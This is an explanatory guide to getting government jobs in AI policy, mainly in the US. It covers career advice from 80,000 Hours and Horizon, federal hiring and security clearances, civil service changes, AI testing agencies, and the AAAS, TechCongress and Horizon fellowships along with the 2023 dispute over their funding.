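# Getting a government job in AI policy in the US, the UK and the EU

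## What government AI jobs are and whether to take one

Governments employ people to work out what to do about artificial intelligence, and then to do it. Some advise a minister or the President. Some draft rules, such as the American controls on exporting advanced chips. Others test AI models for dangerous abilities, or act against companies that break the law. These jobs can overlap. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey of federal offices, Horizon points out that a scientist at a technical agency may also advise on policy when a discussion depends on the technology.

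In the US, most of this work is in the executive branch, the part of the government under the President. The main employers are the White House policy offices, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), is part of Commerce. In the UK, the main employers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), which researches and tests AI models, and the AI Taskforce, a unit set up at the centre of government in 2026. In the EU, the main employer is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

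A civil servant is hired on merit and normally stays when the governing party changes. A political appointee, in the American sense, is an official whom the White House chooses and the President can dismiss at any time. Appointees usually leave when the administration does.

### Where the advice comes from

80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, is one of two organisations that publish much of the practical advice on entering this field. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people. It therefore ranks jobs by how much they might reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A reader with other aims, such as fairer use of algorithms in welfare offices, could reasonably rank them differently.

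The other is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit that places technical experts in government offices and runs a free website called Emerging Tech Policy Careers. The site has more than 100 guides, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), and they mostly explain how institutions work and how to get into them. The audio edition, Horizon's *Policy Career Guides*, includes a guide to testing one's fit for policy work, which starts with tests that take hours or days and builds up to ones that take months or years. Many of the audio guides carry revision dates from 2023 or 2024, and Horizon acknowledged in June 2026 that some of its agency guides were a little outdated.

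80,000 Hours and Horizon are not independent of each other. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's guides, and they share a major funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Both write mainly about the US, and their arguments apply only partly to the UK and the EU.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

*Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019, revised July 2023) suggests that the typical person entering government would probably have little effect, while a few would have a very large one. 80,000 Hours based this on interviews and rough calculations. It divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of officials at each level, which gave about $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $425 million for each political appointee. The group warned that this method counts the same money several times and greatly overstates the influence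 of junior people. A similarly simple model suggested that an employee in Washington would spend, on average, 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the layer just below the appointees.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours advised readers to get a degree from an elite school and, if they had the choice, to take a policy job at a leading AI company over an equally senior one in Washington. It reasoned that the companies mattered more to the development of AI at the time, and that they had fewer senior staff, so each one had more influence. It also expected that moving from a company into government later would be fairly easy.

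That preference is absent from the guide of November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, which compares the White House, federal departments, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. In place of the sums it has five heuristics:

- **Build career capital first.** This is 80,000 Hours' term for the skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs attainable. A congressional intern may spend much of the day answering phones, and will not specialise in AI, but leaves knowing people and knowing how the place works.
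- **Work backwards from the problem.** Someone who worries most about an AI system seizing control might settle on mandatory safety tests as the remedy, and then look for the offices that could require them.
- **Find levers of influence.** Some offices control money or rules. Others, including much of the White House, mostly steer the offices that do.
- **Prepare for policy windows**, the short periods in which an issue suddenly becomes open to change.
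- **Consider personal fit**, because a poor match often ends in burnout.

The guide also puts more weight on speed than the article does. 80,000 Hours thinks anyone who expects the most important decisions to be made within three to five years should choose a short master's degree, a fellowship (a paid, fixed-term placement in a government office) or a job in Congress over a long law degree or a doctorate.

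80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, makes carrying out policy central to its case for government work. It also moves the risk of doing harm, which came late in the 2019 article, into the opening summary. It still includes company jobs, but as one credential among several. Its advice on the Defense Department is more guarded than before. The 2025 guide counted the department among the especially promising places, but in the review 80,000 Hours says it has recommended few roles there because of the potential for harm. 80,000 Hours still advises, as it did in 2019, against starting in a low-level job in a federal department.

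The evidence, however, has not improved. 80,000 Hours calls its 2025 picks best guesses and its 2026 review a medium-depth investigation. The 2019 calculations were crude, but the 2026 review has no figures on how many entrants reach influential posts.

### The case for going in

The review's argument starts from the US government's authority over the leading American AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. A research group's proposal changes nothing until someone in government writes it into a bill or turns it into an enforceable rule. 80,000 Hours believes that this stage, which involves bargaining between agencies and drafting language that will hold up, is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas.

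The review's cautionary example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl drove the increase. This is good evidence that passing a law does not settle a problem. It is weaker evidence for the claim about bottlenecks, because focusing on the wrong drug was a failure of foresight that better ideas might have helped prevent. The bottleneck claim is a plausible judgement.

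Timing also matters, because Congress can pass laws soon after an issue gains public attention. It passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. People who already had the knowledge and contacts could act in that time, and 80,000 Hours argues that those who start learning a subject once it is in the news may be too late.

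A more recent example comes from AI itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The Treasury had done very little on AI policy until then. By June, Horizon recounts, an executive order had put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and made it co-lead the effort to measure what models can do in cyberattacks. This part of the case rests on the historical record and is the best supported. The Treasury example also suggests that trying to pick the right office years ahead is unlikely to work, because few observers would have named the Treasury.

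Finally, politicians don't have time to master every subject, so they rely on staff they trust. 80,000 Hours concludes that even fairly junior people can make a big difference. The support for this comes largely from the older interviews, in which most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could describe a large good effect they had had, more often by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a useful one. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and the people telling them were not junior.

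Staffing levels offer some independent support. Horizon says some agencies with important tasks under the 2026 directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff, so one more expert can visibly extend what an office does. Horizon was recruiting for a new fellowship in the same article, so it had reason to stress the shortage. Even so, the shortage helps reconcile the advice that junior people matter with the advice that a junior civil service job is a poor start. A newcomer with scarce knowledge may be heard at once in a tiny team, but a junior generalist in a large department probably won't be.

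### What it costs

Promotion in government is slow, which is a bigger drawback when AI is advancing quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is among those who believe companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027. If they are right, someone who takes a junior government job now will still be fairly junior when governments make the most important decisions.

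The work also wears people out. 80,000 Hours found that officials who want to rise quickly often work up to 80 hours a week, and the 2026 review also lists low job security and constant turnover among colleagues and bosses. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, from early 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI governance asks whether to leave. The employee had doubted the value of the job even before the new administration began cutting the workforce. The adviser thought that staying could be worth it because so few officials understood AI, but not if it made the employee miserable. She also warned that competition for non-profit jobs might be stiff because other federal staff were trying to leave too.

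In the US, having worked for one party, or even donated to it, can keep a person from being appointed to many roles while the other party holds the White House. Most AI jobs in the British civil service and the European Commission don't depend on party ties.

The most serious drawback in the review is that an official can make things worse. 80,000 Hours rates this risk as higher than in most other AI governance work because government decisions reach everyone and are hard to reverse, which is also why it rates the potential benefit so highly. A bad rule may stay in force for years, while a think tank can withdraw a misguided report. An official might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easy for the other to dismiss. They might also give the public the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or hold back a technology that would have done a great deal of good.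 No one has measured how often such things happen, and the officials responsible may never learn that they did harm.

### Companies, think tanks and advocacy groups

The obvious alternatives to working in government are jobs on an AI company's policy team, at a think tank (which researches policy and tries to get officials to adopt its ideas) and at an advocacy group (which campaigns and lobbies for a cause).

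Company staff are closest to the technology, which was the main argument in 2019 for joining them. By autumn 2026, the tone at 80,000 Hours had changed. Its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, urged staff at AI companies to ask whether their present role was still their best opportunity, and to move if it was not. Think tanks and advocacy groups have no formal power, and their influence is sporadic. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours' readers that if such places were judged by the policies they got adopted, "most would probably fail most of the time."

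Think tanks offer more room to think and speak than government jobs. White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them, and national security officials cannot discuss much of what they do. Companies can be stricter still. In a complaint published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts barring them from criticising Google for life. *Takeaways on US policy careers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, as many think tank staff do, that outsiders can shape policy because government employees lack the time, and sometimes the expertise or authority, to do everything themselves. But think tanks depend on funders and on good relations with the offices they hope to influence, which constrains them too.

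Government pays clearly less than companies but only slightly less than research institutes, if two advertisements from August 2026 are any guide. Both appeared on the *Opportunities Board*, a vacancy list for people in the effective altruism movement. The Centre for the Governance of AI offered $134,500 to $170,000 for a research fellow in Washington. A government job testing AI for national security at Fort Belvoir, a US Army base in Virginia, paid $121,785 to $158,322.

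People often move between government, think tanks and companies, though some moves are harder than others. Think tanks employ officials whose party has lost power, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into a new administration. Moving from a company into government may be harder than 80,000 Hours supposed in 2019. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) attributes the government's failure to compete with industry to pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require new officials to sell shares.

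Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, argues for founding new organisations instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that most of the institutions that advanced AI requires do not exist yet. Aviation has one agency to regulate safety and another to investigate crashes, and AI similarly needs organisations that can test the most advanced models independently, investigate incidents and check what companies say about safety. He thinks many such projects could get philanthropic funding but lack people willing to build them. Muehlhauser has long experience in the field, but he is also a funder looking for people to start these projects.

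The best reply is that the American aviation bodies in the analogy are government agencies with legal powers, while a private evaluator sees only what a company lets it see. When the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted much of the report. This reply is stronger for some government offices than for others. The EU's AI Office can enforce binding rules on the companies it oversees, but the American testing centre was still working through voluntary agreements with developers in June 2026, and 80,000 Hours put its budget that November at about $15 million a year.

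## Getting hired by a US federal agency or the White House

Most civilian jobs in the executive branch are in the competitive service, which employed about 1.2 million people in September 2024. Agencies must advertise these jobs and choose on merit. Congress created the system in 1883 to replace one in which jobs went largely to political supporters and personal contacts.

Openings have become scarcer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (March 2026) reported that more than 387,000 federal employees had left through firings, layoffs and buyouts since President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while the government had hired about 123,000. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Some notices for AI work don't mention AI, so searching only for that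 term will miss them.

### From the vacancy notice to the first day

Agencies post their vacancies on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website. Each notice lists the duties, pay, qualifications and closing date. Applicants should first read the section headed "This job is open to", because some jobs are open only to certain groups, such as current federal employees.

The application consists of a résumé, supporting documents and usually a questionnaire about the applicant's experience. In 2025 the Trump administration added four essay questions for jobs at grade GS-5 and above on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), the questions cover the applicant's commitment to the Constitution, ideas for making government more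 efficient, work ethic, and how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and priorities. For the last question, applicants are asked to name one or two specific orders or initiatives, so anyone applying for an AI job should know the current ones.

After the notice closes, the agency's personnel staff sort the applicants and send the highest-rated group to the hiring official. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) found that in 90% of competitive notices open to the public, agencies relied solely on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé check by personnel staff. A strong candidate who describes their experience modestly, or in different terms from the notice, may therefore be rejected before anyone who understands AI reads their application. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, wants agencies to use a proper skills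 test for every post by the 2027 financial year, up from about 20% of posts in 2024.

Veterans' preference also applies at this stage. It gives eligible veterans an advantage over other applicants, and an agency normally can't pass over a qualified veteran for a similarly rated non-veteran. Applicants who qualify have to claim it and send proof.

The hiring official then interviews some of the remaining candidates, sometimes in several rounds, and picks one. The first offer is tentative. USAJOBS's *How does the application process work?* explains that the background investigation begins once the candidate accepts, and the offer becomes final only when the investigation and any extra security checks are complete. The agency then sets a start date. Resigning from another job before then is risky.

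In the 2024 financial year, hiring took 101 days on average. The Federation of American Scientists broke this down into 55 days from the manager's request to the accepted offer and another 46 days until the new employee started. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set a target of 80 days for both 2026 and 2027. Under an executive order of October 2025, a committee in each agency must now approve every vacancy before hiring begins.

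### Faster routes

The excepted service consists of posts that agencies can fill outside the standard competitive hiring process. Mahmood notes that under two of its categories, Schedules A and B, an agency can generally recruit a particular person without the usual procedures. Some of these appointments are temporary. An agency can also borrow staff from a university or non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their employer.

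Direct hire authority lets an agency fill competitive service jobs without rating and ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. OPM has authorised it for technical AI jobs through 2028. Five of the six occupations it originally covered are technical, such as data scientist and computer engineer. The sixth, management and program analyst, is the most likely to suit someone with a policy background. Brookings found that nearly 33% of AI job notices used some kind of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical notices.

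### Citizenship and security clearances

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Agencies can make exceptions, for instance when no qualified citizen is available, but non-citizens can't count on one. 80,000 Hours suggests think tanks as the main alternative. It says some congressional jobs are open to green card holders, though they have a harder time getting them.

All new employees go through a background check, but only those who will handle classified information need a security clearance. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and some intelligence work requires special access in addition to Top Secret. People can't apply for a clearance on their own, because a government agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor them for a particular job. Most jobs that require a clearance are therefore open to applicants without one, though some job notices ask for an active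 clearance.

The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances and drug use, and investigators check the answers. Unpaid debts, recent illegal drug use and close ties to foreign governments or citizens often count against the candidate, though none is automatically disqualifying. Lying about them usually hurts the candidate's chances more than admitting them.

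Security clearances take from weeks to many months, and Top Secret cases generally take longest. DoD Civilian Careers, the Defense Department's recruitment site, tells candidates to ask the personnel security specialist handling their case, because requirements and timing vary by post. Some agencies let people start work on an interim clearance while the investigation continues.

### Civil servants and political appointees

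Political appointees don't go through the competitive civil service hiring process, and nearly all of them are affiliated with the President's party. 80,000 Hours considers their jobs more influential than civil service jobs because appointees set an agency's direction, which civil servants mostly carry out. Jobs in the White House policy offices are among the hardest to get. They often go to people with long-standing government relationships, who usually get in through a senior agency post, a fellowship or a political appointment.

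Appointees come and go quickly, even within one administration. David Sacks, the President's main AI adviser, left that role in early 2026 for an outside advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person carrying on their work.

In July 2025, President Trump created another category of appointee, Schedule G, for people who make or advocate policy and are expected to leave with the President. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the administration had hired people under Schedule G by October 2026, although the category did not yet exist in regulation. OPM maintained that the President's order had established it.

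Civil servants have traditionally accepted less influence in exchange for more job security. 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior post. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant experience outside government and can enter at a higher level.

Changes since January 2025 have weakened the job security that used to offset this drawback. New civil servants are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which can last up to three years depending on the agency. Megerian and Price (2025) reported that the administration told agencies in February 2025 to dismiss almost everyone still on probation.

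Many senior staff have lost protection too. On June 3, 2026, President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The government can dismiss them at will, and they can no longer appeal a firing, demotion or suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that, according to the Office of Personnel Management, 97% of the positions were at GS-15, the top of the pay scale, or above. Commerce and Treasury, which both have major roles in AI policy, were among the five departments with the most positions transferred. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies use AI, moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518, including some at GS-13 and GS-14.

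OPM argues that people who influence policy should be as accountable as employees elsewhere, and its rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination. The unions answer that officials who can be fired at any time will be afraid to report wrongdoing. McKenzie (2026) noted in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that three lawsuits against the policy were still under way in June. The order covered far fewer people than the 50,000 OPM first estimated, but Bednar expects the administration to add more. Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that by August agencies were advertising vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career or marking them for conversion.

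These changes strengthen the case for 80,000 Hours' advice. A junior recruit is easy to dismiss at first, gains protection after probation, and may lose it again on reaching the kind of post they were working towards. Still, many junior and mid-level staff who have completed probation keep their appeal rights. In August 2026, OPM also set a goal that at least 33% of external hires should be early in their careers.

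### The talent surge of 2023–2024

The risks of being a new employee were clearest for people who joined in the Biden administration's National AI Talent Surge. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly (Executive Order 14110). The Office of Personnel Management gave agencies direct hire authority and let them make temporary excepted appointments of up to four years.

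Applications rose sharply. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that by the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and related jobs, and special technology programmes had added 22. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 and reported needing over 350 beyond that. Lawfare reported that by October 2024 the White House put the total hired at 250.

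Not all of these people worked on policy. The task force wanted some to write and enforce rules for AI, but others built tools, for example to shorten waiting times at the Social Security Administration.

Most of the AI experts hired under President Biden lost their jobs soon after President Trump took office, former officials told TIME in April 2025. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts and had since resigned, estimated that about 10% of them were still in government. There is no official count. Bennett explains in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that many were easy to fire because they were on probation or fixed-term contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, fired thousands of such employees. Other AI experts worked for technology teams that the department took over or closed.

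That same April, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience of building and deploying AI. The government still wanted AI expertise, but it dismissed many people who had it. The surge brought people in quickly but left them vulnerable to dismissal, since most were new and some had only temporary contracts. Before accepting such a post, it is worth asking how long it lasts, when probation ends and what appeal rights come with it.

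### Tech Force and the older fellowships

OPM launched its own recruitment drive, Tech Force, in December 2025. It places early-career technologists in agencies for up to two years, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. Mahmood reports over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. OPM handles applications and review centrally, and agencies then hire the candidates and pay their salaries.

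Even with this central process, people were slow to start work. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May, it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The May figures exaggerate the delay somewhat, because many of the 200 had probably only just accepted. But the programme had reached only half its goal nearly a year after its launch.

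Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed the lengthy onboarding process between hiring people and putting them to work. Pete Waterman, who runs a government programme that vets cloud software, was temporarily placed on leave after complaining in a public post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. Kupor, OPM's director, said Tech Force was "going really well", and OPM still expected to reach 1,000 hires.

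Tech Force mainly suits engineers. It could lead to policy work, but it doesn't automatically lead to a permanent job. A bill introduced in the House in November 2026 would give Tech Force members a faster path to one (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

Some of the older government-run fellowships still appear in career guides without a clear indication of whether they are recruiting:

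- **Presidential Management Fellows** was for people with advanced degrees. President Trump ordered OPM in February 2025 to begin closing it. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review still names it as a way into the White House, but applicants should treat it as closed unless OPM announces a new round.
- **Presidential Innovation Fellows** places experienced technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. Brookings still included it among the government's fixed-term programmes in April 2026. Applicants should check for an open round before planning around it.
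- **US Digital Corps** offers early-career technologists two years in an agency, and was designed to end in a permanent job. Its largest class yet graduated in July 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*. That class would have started around 2024, so its size says little about current recruitment.

Outside organisations such as AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon run separate fellowships with their own application processes.

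### CAISSI as an employer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious employer for someone who wants to test advanced AI models for the US government. The Commerce Department created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, and Axios reported that the cuts might "gut" the AI Safety Institute.

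In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Its leadership has changed even faster. In April 2026, the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration after refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted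 use of its technology.

The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this version, it picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether he had started, and the department did not give a reason. The Associated Press later described the director as "hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version. The case shows that experience at an AI company can become a political liability, though one case involving a director doesn't mean that CAISI turns away junior staff from Anthropic.

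Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department hadn't said so when it announced it in April. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

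Staff have also lost some of their independence. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. The centre had stopped by November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials also said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politics might influence the findings, while others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money.

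The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. 80,000 Hours reported $15 million the same month. On either figure, CAISI can afford only a small staff. It also has no permanent basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for Congress to give it one, which would make it harder for a future administration to close.

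## US fellowships run by outside organisations, and the dispute over their funding

Non-profits recruit technical experts, place them in government offices that want help, and usually cover their pay for a year or two. The main programmes for AI policy are the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the TechCongress fellowships and the Horizon Fellowship. Fellows avoid the slow federal hiring process, but their positions are temporary and part of their pay may come from a donor with an interest in the policies they work on.

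### Who selects, pays and supervises

The outside organisation picks the fellows, trains them and introduces them to offices. The fellow and the office must then both agree to the match. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a six-week process in which fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and three meeting offices that might want a fellow.

After that, the office is in charge. TechCongress fellows report to a senior staff member in the office. Horizon pays its fellows a salary and benefits, but the host directs their work, according to Opportunity Desk, a listings site that carried the call for 2027 applicants. At AAAS, the host can provide some of the money. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* mentions annual reports to "hosting agencies and/or other funders".

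The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay fellows in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The same law lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Fellows in Congress must also follow House and Senate ethics rules on matters such as gifts and paid speeches.

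Fellows are supposed to serve the office they work in, whoever pays them. AAAS's *Step 7*, the agreement that applicants signed in 2023, barred fellows from giving special consideration to any sponsor, including AAAS.

### The AAAS fellowships

AAAS runs the largest of the three programmes. The 2025–26 class has 148 fellows, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Fellows start in September and serve for a year, which some extend. The hosts listed in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* for 2026–27 include the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State, as well as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre. A fellowship at the institute need not involve AI.

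Applicants must be US citizens with a doctorate in science or a master's degree in engineering, according to the University of Chicago. AAAS expects the engineers to be highly experienced. Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant* gives the stipend as $99,000 to $129,000 a year.

Six of the 2025–26 fellows in Congress belonged to a special AI group. For 2026–27, AAAS let people apply to this group directly and encouraged candidates from industry (Vanderbilt University, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025). AAAS says many of its more than 4,000 former fellows stay in policy and others go to universities, companies or non-profits, but it gives no proportions.

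The programme used to be bigger. An older 80,000 Hours guide put the intake at nearly 300 fellows a year, almost all in the executive branch. The two figures may count fellows slightly differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain a fall of about half.

Cuts at the host agencies are a likely cause. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* found that 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, maths or health left the federal workforce between December 2024 and the end of 2025. The National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency lost some of the largest shares. The foundation is still on the AAAS list of hosts for 2026–27, but the Environmental Protection Agency isn't. AAAS has begun placing a few fellows in non-profits, companies and think tanks. Applicants who want to join a particular agency should ask whether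 it has confirmed a place.

### TechCongress

TechCongress has two tracks. The early-career track is for people with two to six years of experience, including graduate study. It runs from January to October 2027 and pays $6,500 a month, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. The senior track lasts a full year and is for people with at least eight years of experience. *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists its 2026 stipend as $96,750.

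Applicants don't need a computer science degree, but they must understand technology well enough to explain it to people who don't. They must be US citizens or eligible for DACA, the programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Applications for 2027 have closed, and the next round opens in summer 2027.

TechCongress takes eight to ten weeks to select its fellows. Applicants write two essays and a policy memo, and the first reviewers read them without knowing the applicants' names. Two interviews and reference checks follow. TechCongress doesn't forbid using AI to write the application, but it points out that every other applicant can use the same models.

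TechCongress had 15 fellows in 2026. Recent applicant numbers are harder to find. About 200 people applied in the first round in 2015, roughly half of them on the last day, according to TechCongress' *Selections*.

TechCongress has also tried placing people in agencies. Its *AI Security Fellowship* offered experienced technologists a year in departments such as Commerce and Energy, starting in August or September 2024, to help carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when anyone who had started on time was less than halfway through the year. The fellowship is no longer taking applications.

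### The Horizon Fellowship

Horizon is the most specialised of the three, focusing on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It funds people to work for one or two years in executive branch offices, Congress or Washington think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in early 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, including some in the White House, and was preparing another 35, its largest group so far.

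It also pays the most. For 2027, the base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The year before, the base salary for fellows was $113,000, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

Horizon puts less weight on formal credentials than AAAS does, and has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Most federal jobs require citizenship, so non-citizens should ask which hosts could take them. Applications for 2027 closed on August 30, 2026.

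Many fellows receive full-time job offers from their host office or elsewhere in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article doesn't give a proportion.

Horizon's newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who already have relevant experience. Horizon places these fellows only in the executive branch, to work on AI security, and wants them to start as soon as possible. The regular fellowship is the better fit for someone changing careers.

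### From Congress to an agency

A year in Congress can help someone get an executive branch job later. Fellows may prepare hearings, draft letters questioning an agency's actions and help write laws that agencies will have to carry out. They learn how agencies work and meet people who can tell them about openings. When a party wins the White House, some of its congressional staff move into the new administration and recruit people they know.

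But few TechCongress fellows seem to go straight to an agency. TechCongress estimates that a third of its fellows stay in government, counting both Congress and the executive branch. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the first 130, more than a quarter, became full-time congressional staff. If both figures are right, only a handful can have joined the executive branch. TechCongress' *About Us* claims that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the "public sector", which is compatible with the one-third estimate only if the term includes think tanks and civil society groups.

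The main obstacle is party affiliation, because TechCongress is nonpartisan but places fellows in partisan offices. Of the 15 fellows listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, eight worked for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Even committees usually have separate staffs for the majority and minority. Under President Trump, a year with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent Democrat, is likely to rule out a political appointment, while a year with a Republican senator could help.

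Civil service jobs are more open, because agencies are supposed to hire on merit. But since 2025 applicants have had to explain how they would advance the President's priorities, which may be awkward for someone who has just spent a year opposing them. A fellow who mainly wants to work in an agency should therefore try for a direct placement in one first.

### The 2023 controversy

Politico investigated Horizon and its first major funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows, and Politico wrote that it had "effectively created" Horizon.

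By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees.

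Open Philanthropy had close ties to the companies such laws would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance work, sat on Anthropic's board.

Critics mainly worried about the fellows' influence on Congress and their funders' conflicts of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative disasters and away from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also expected licensing to protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, whatever advice they give.

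Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, also argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Both men pointed out that AAAS and TechCongress place fellows in Congress too.

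The offices also defended their fellows. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

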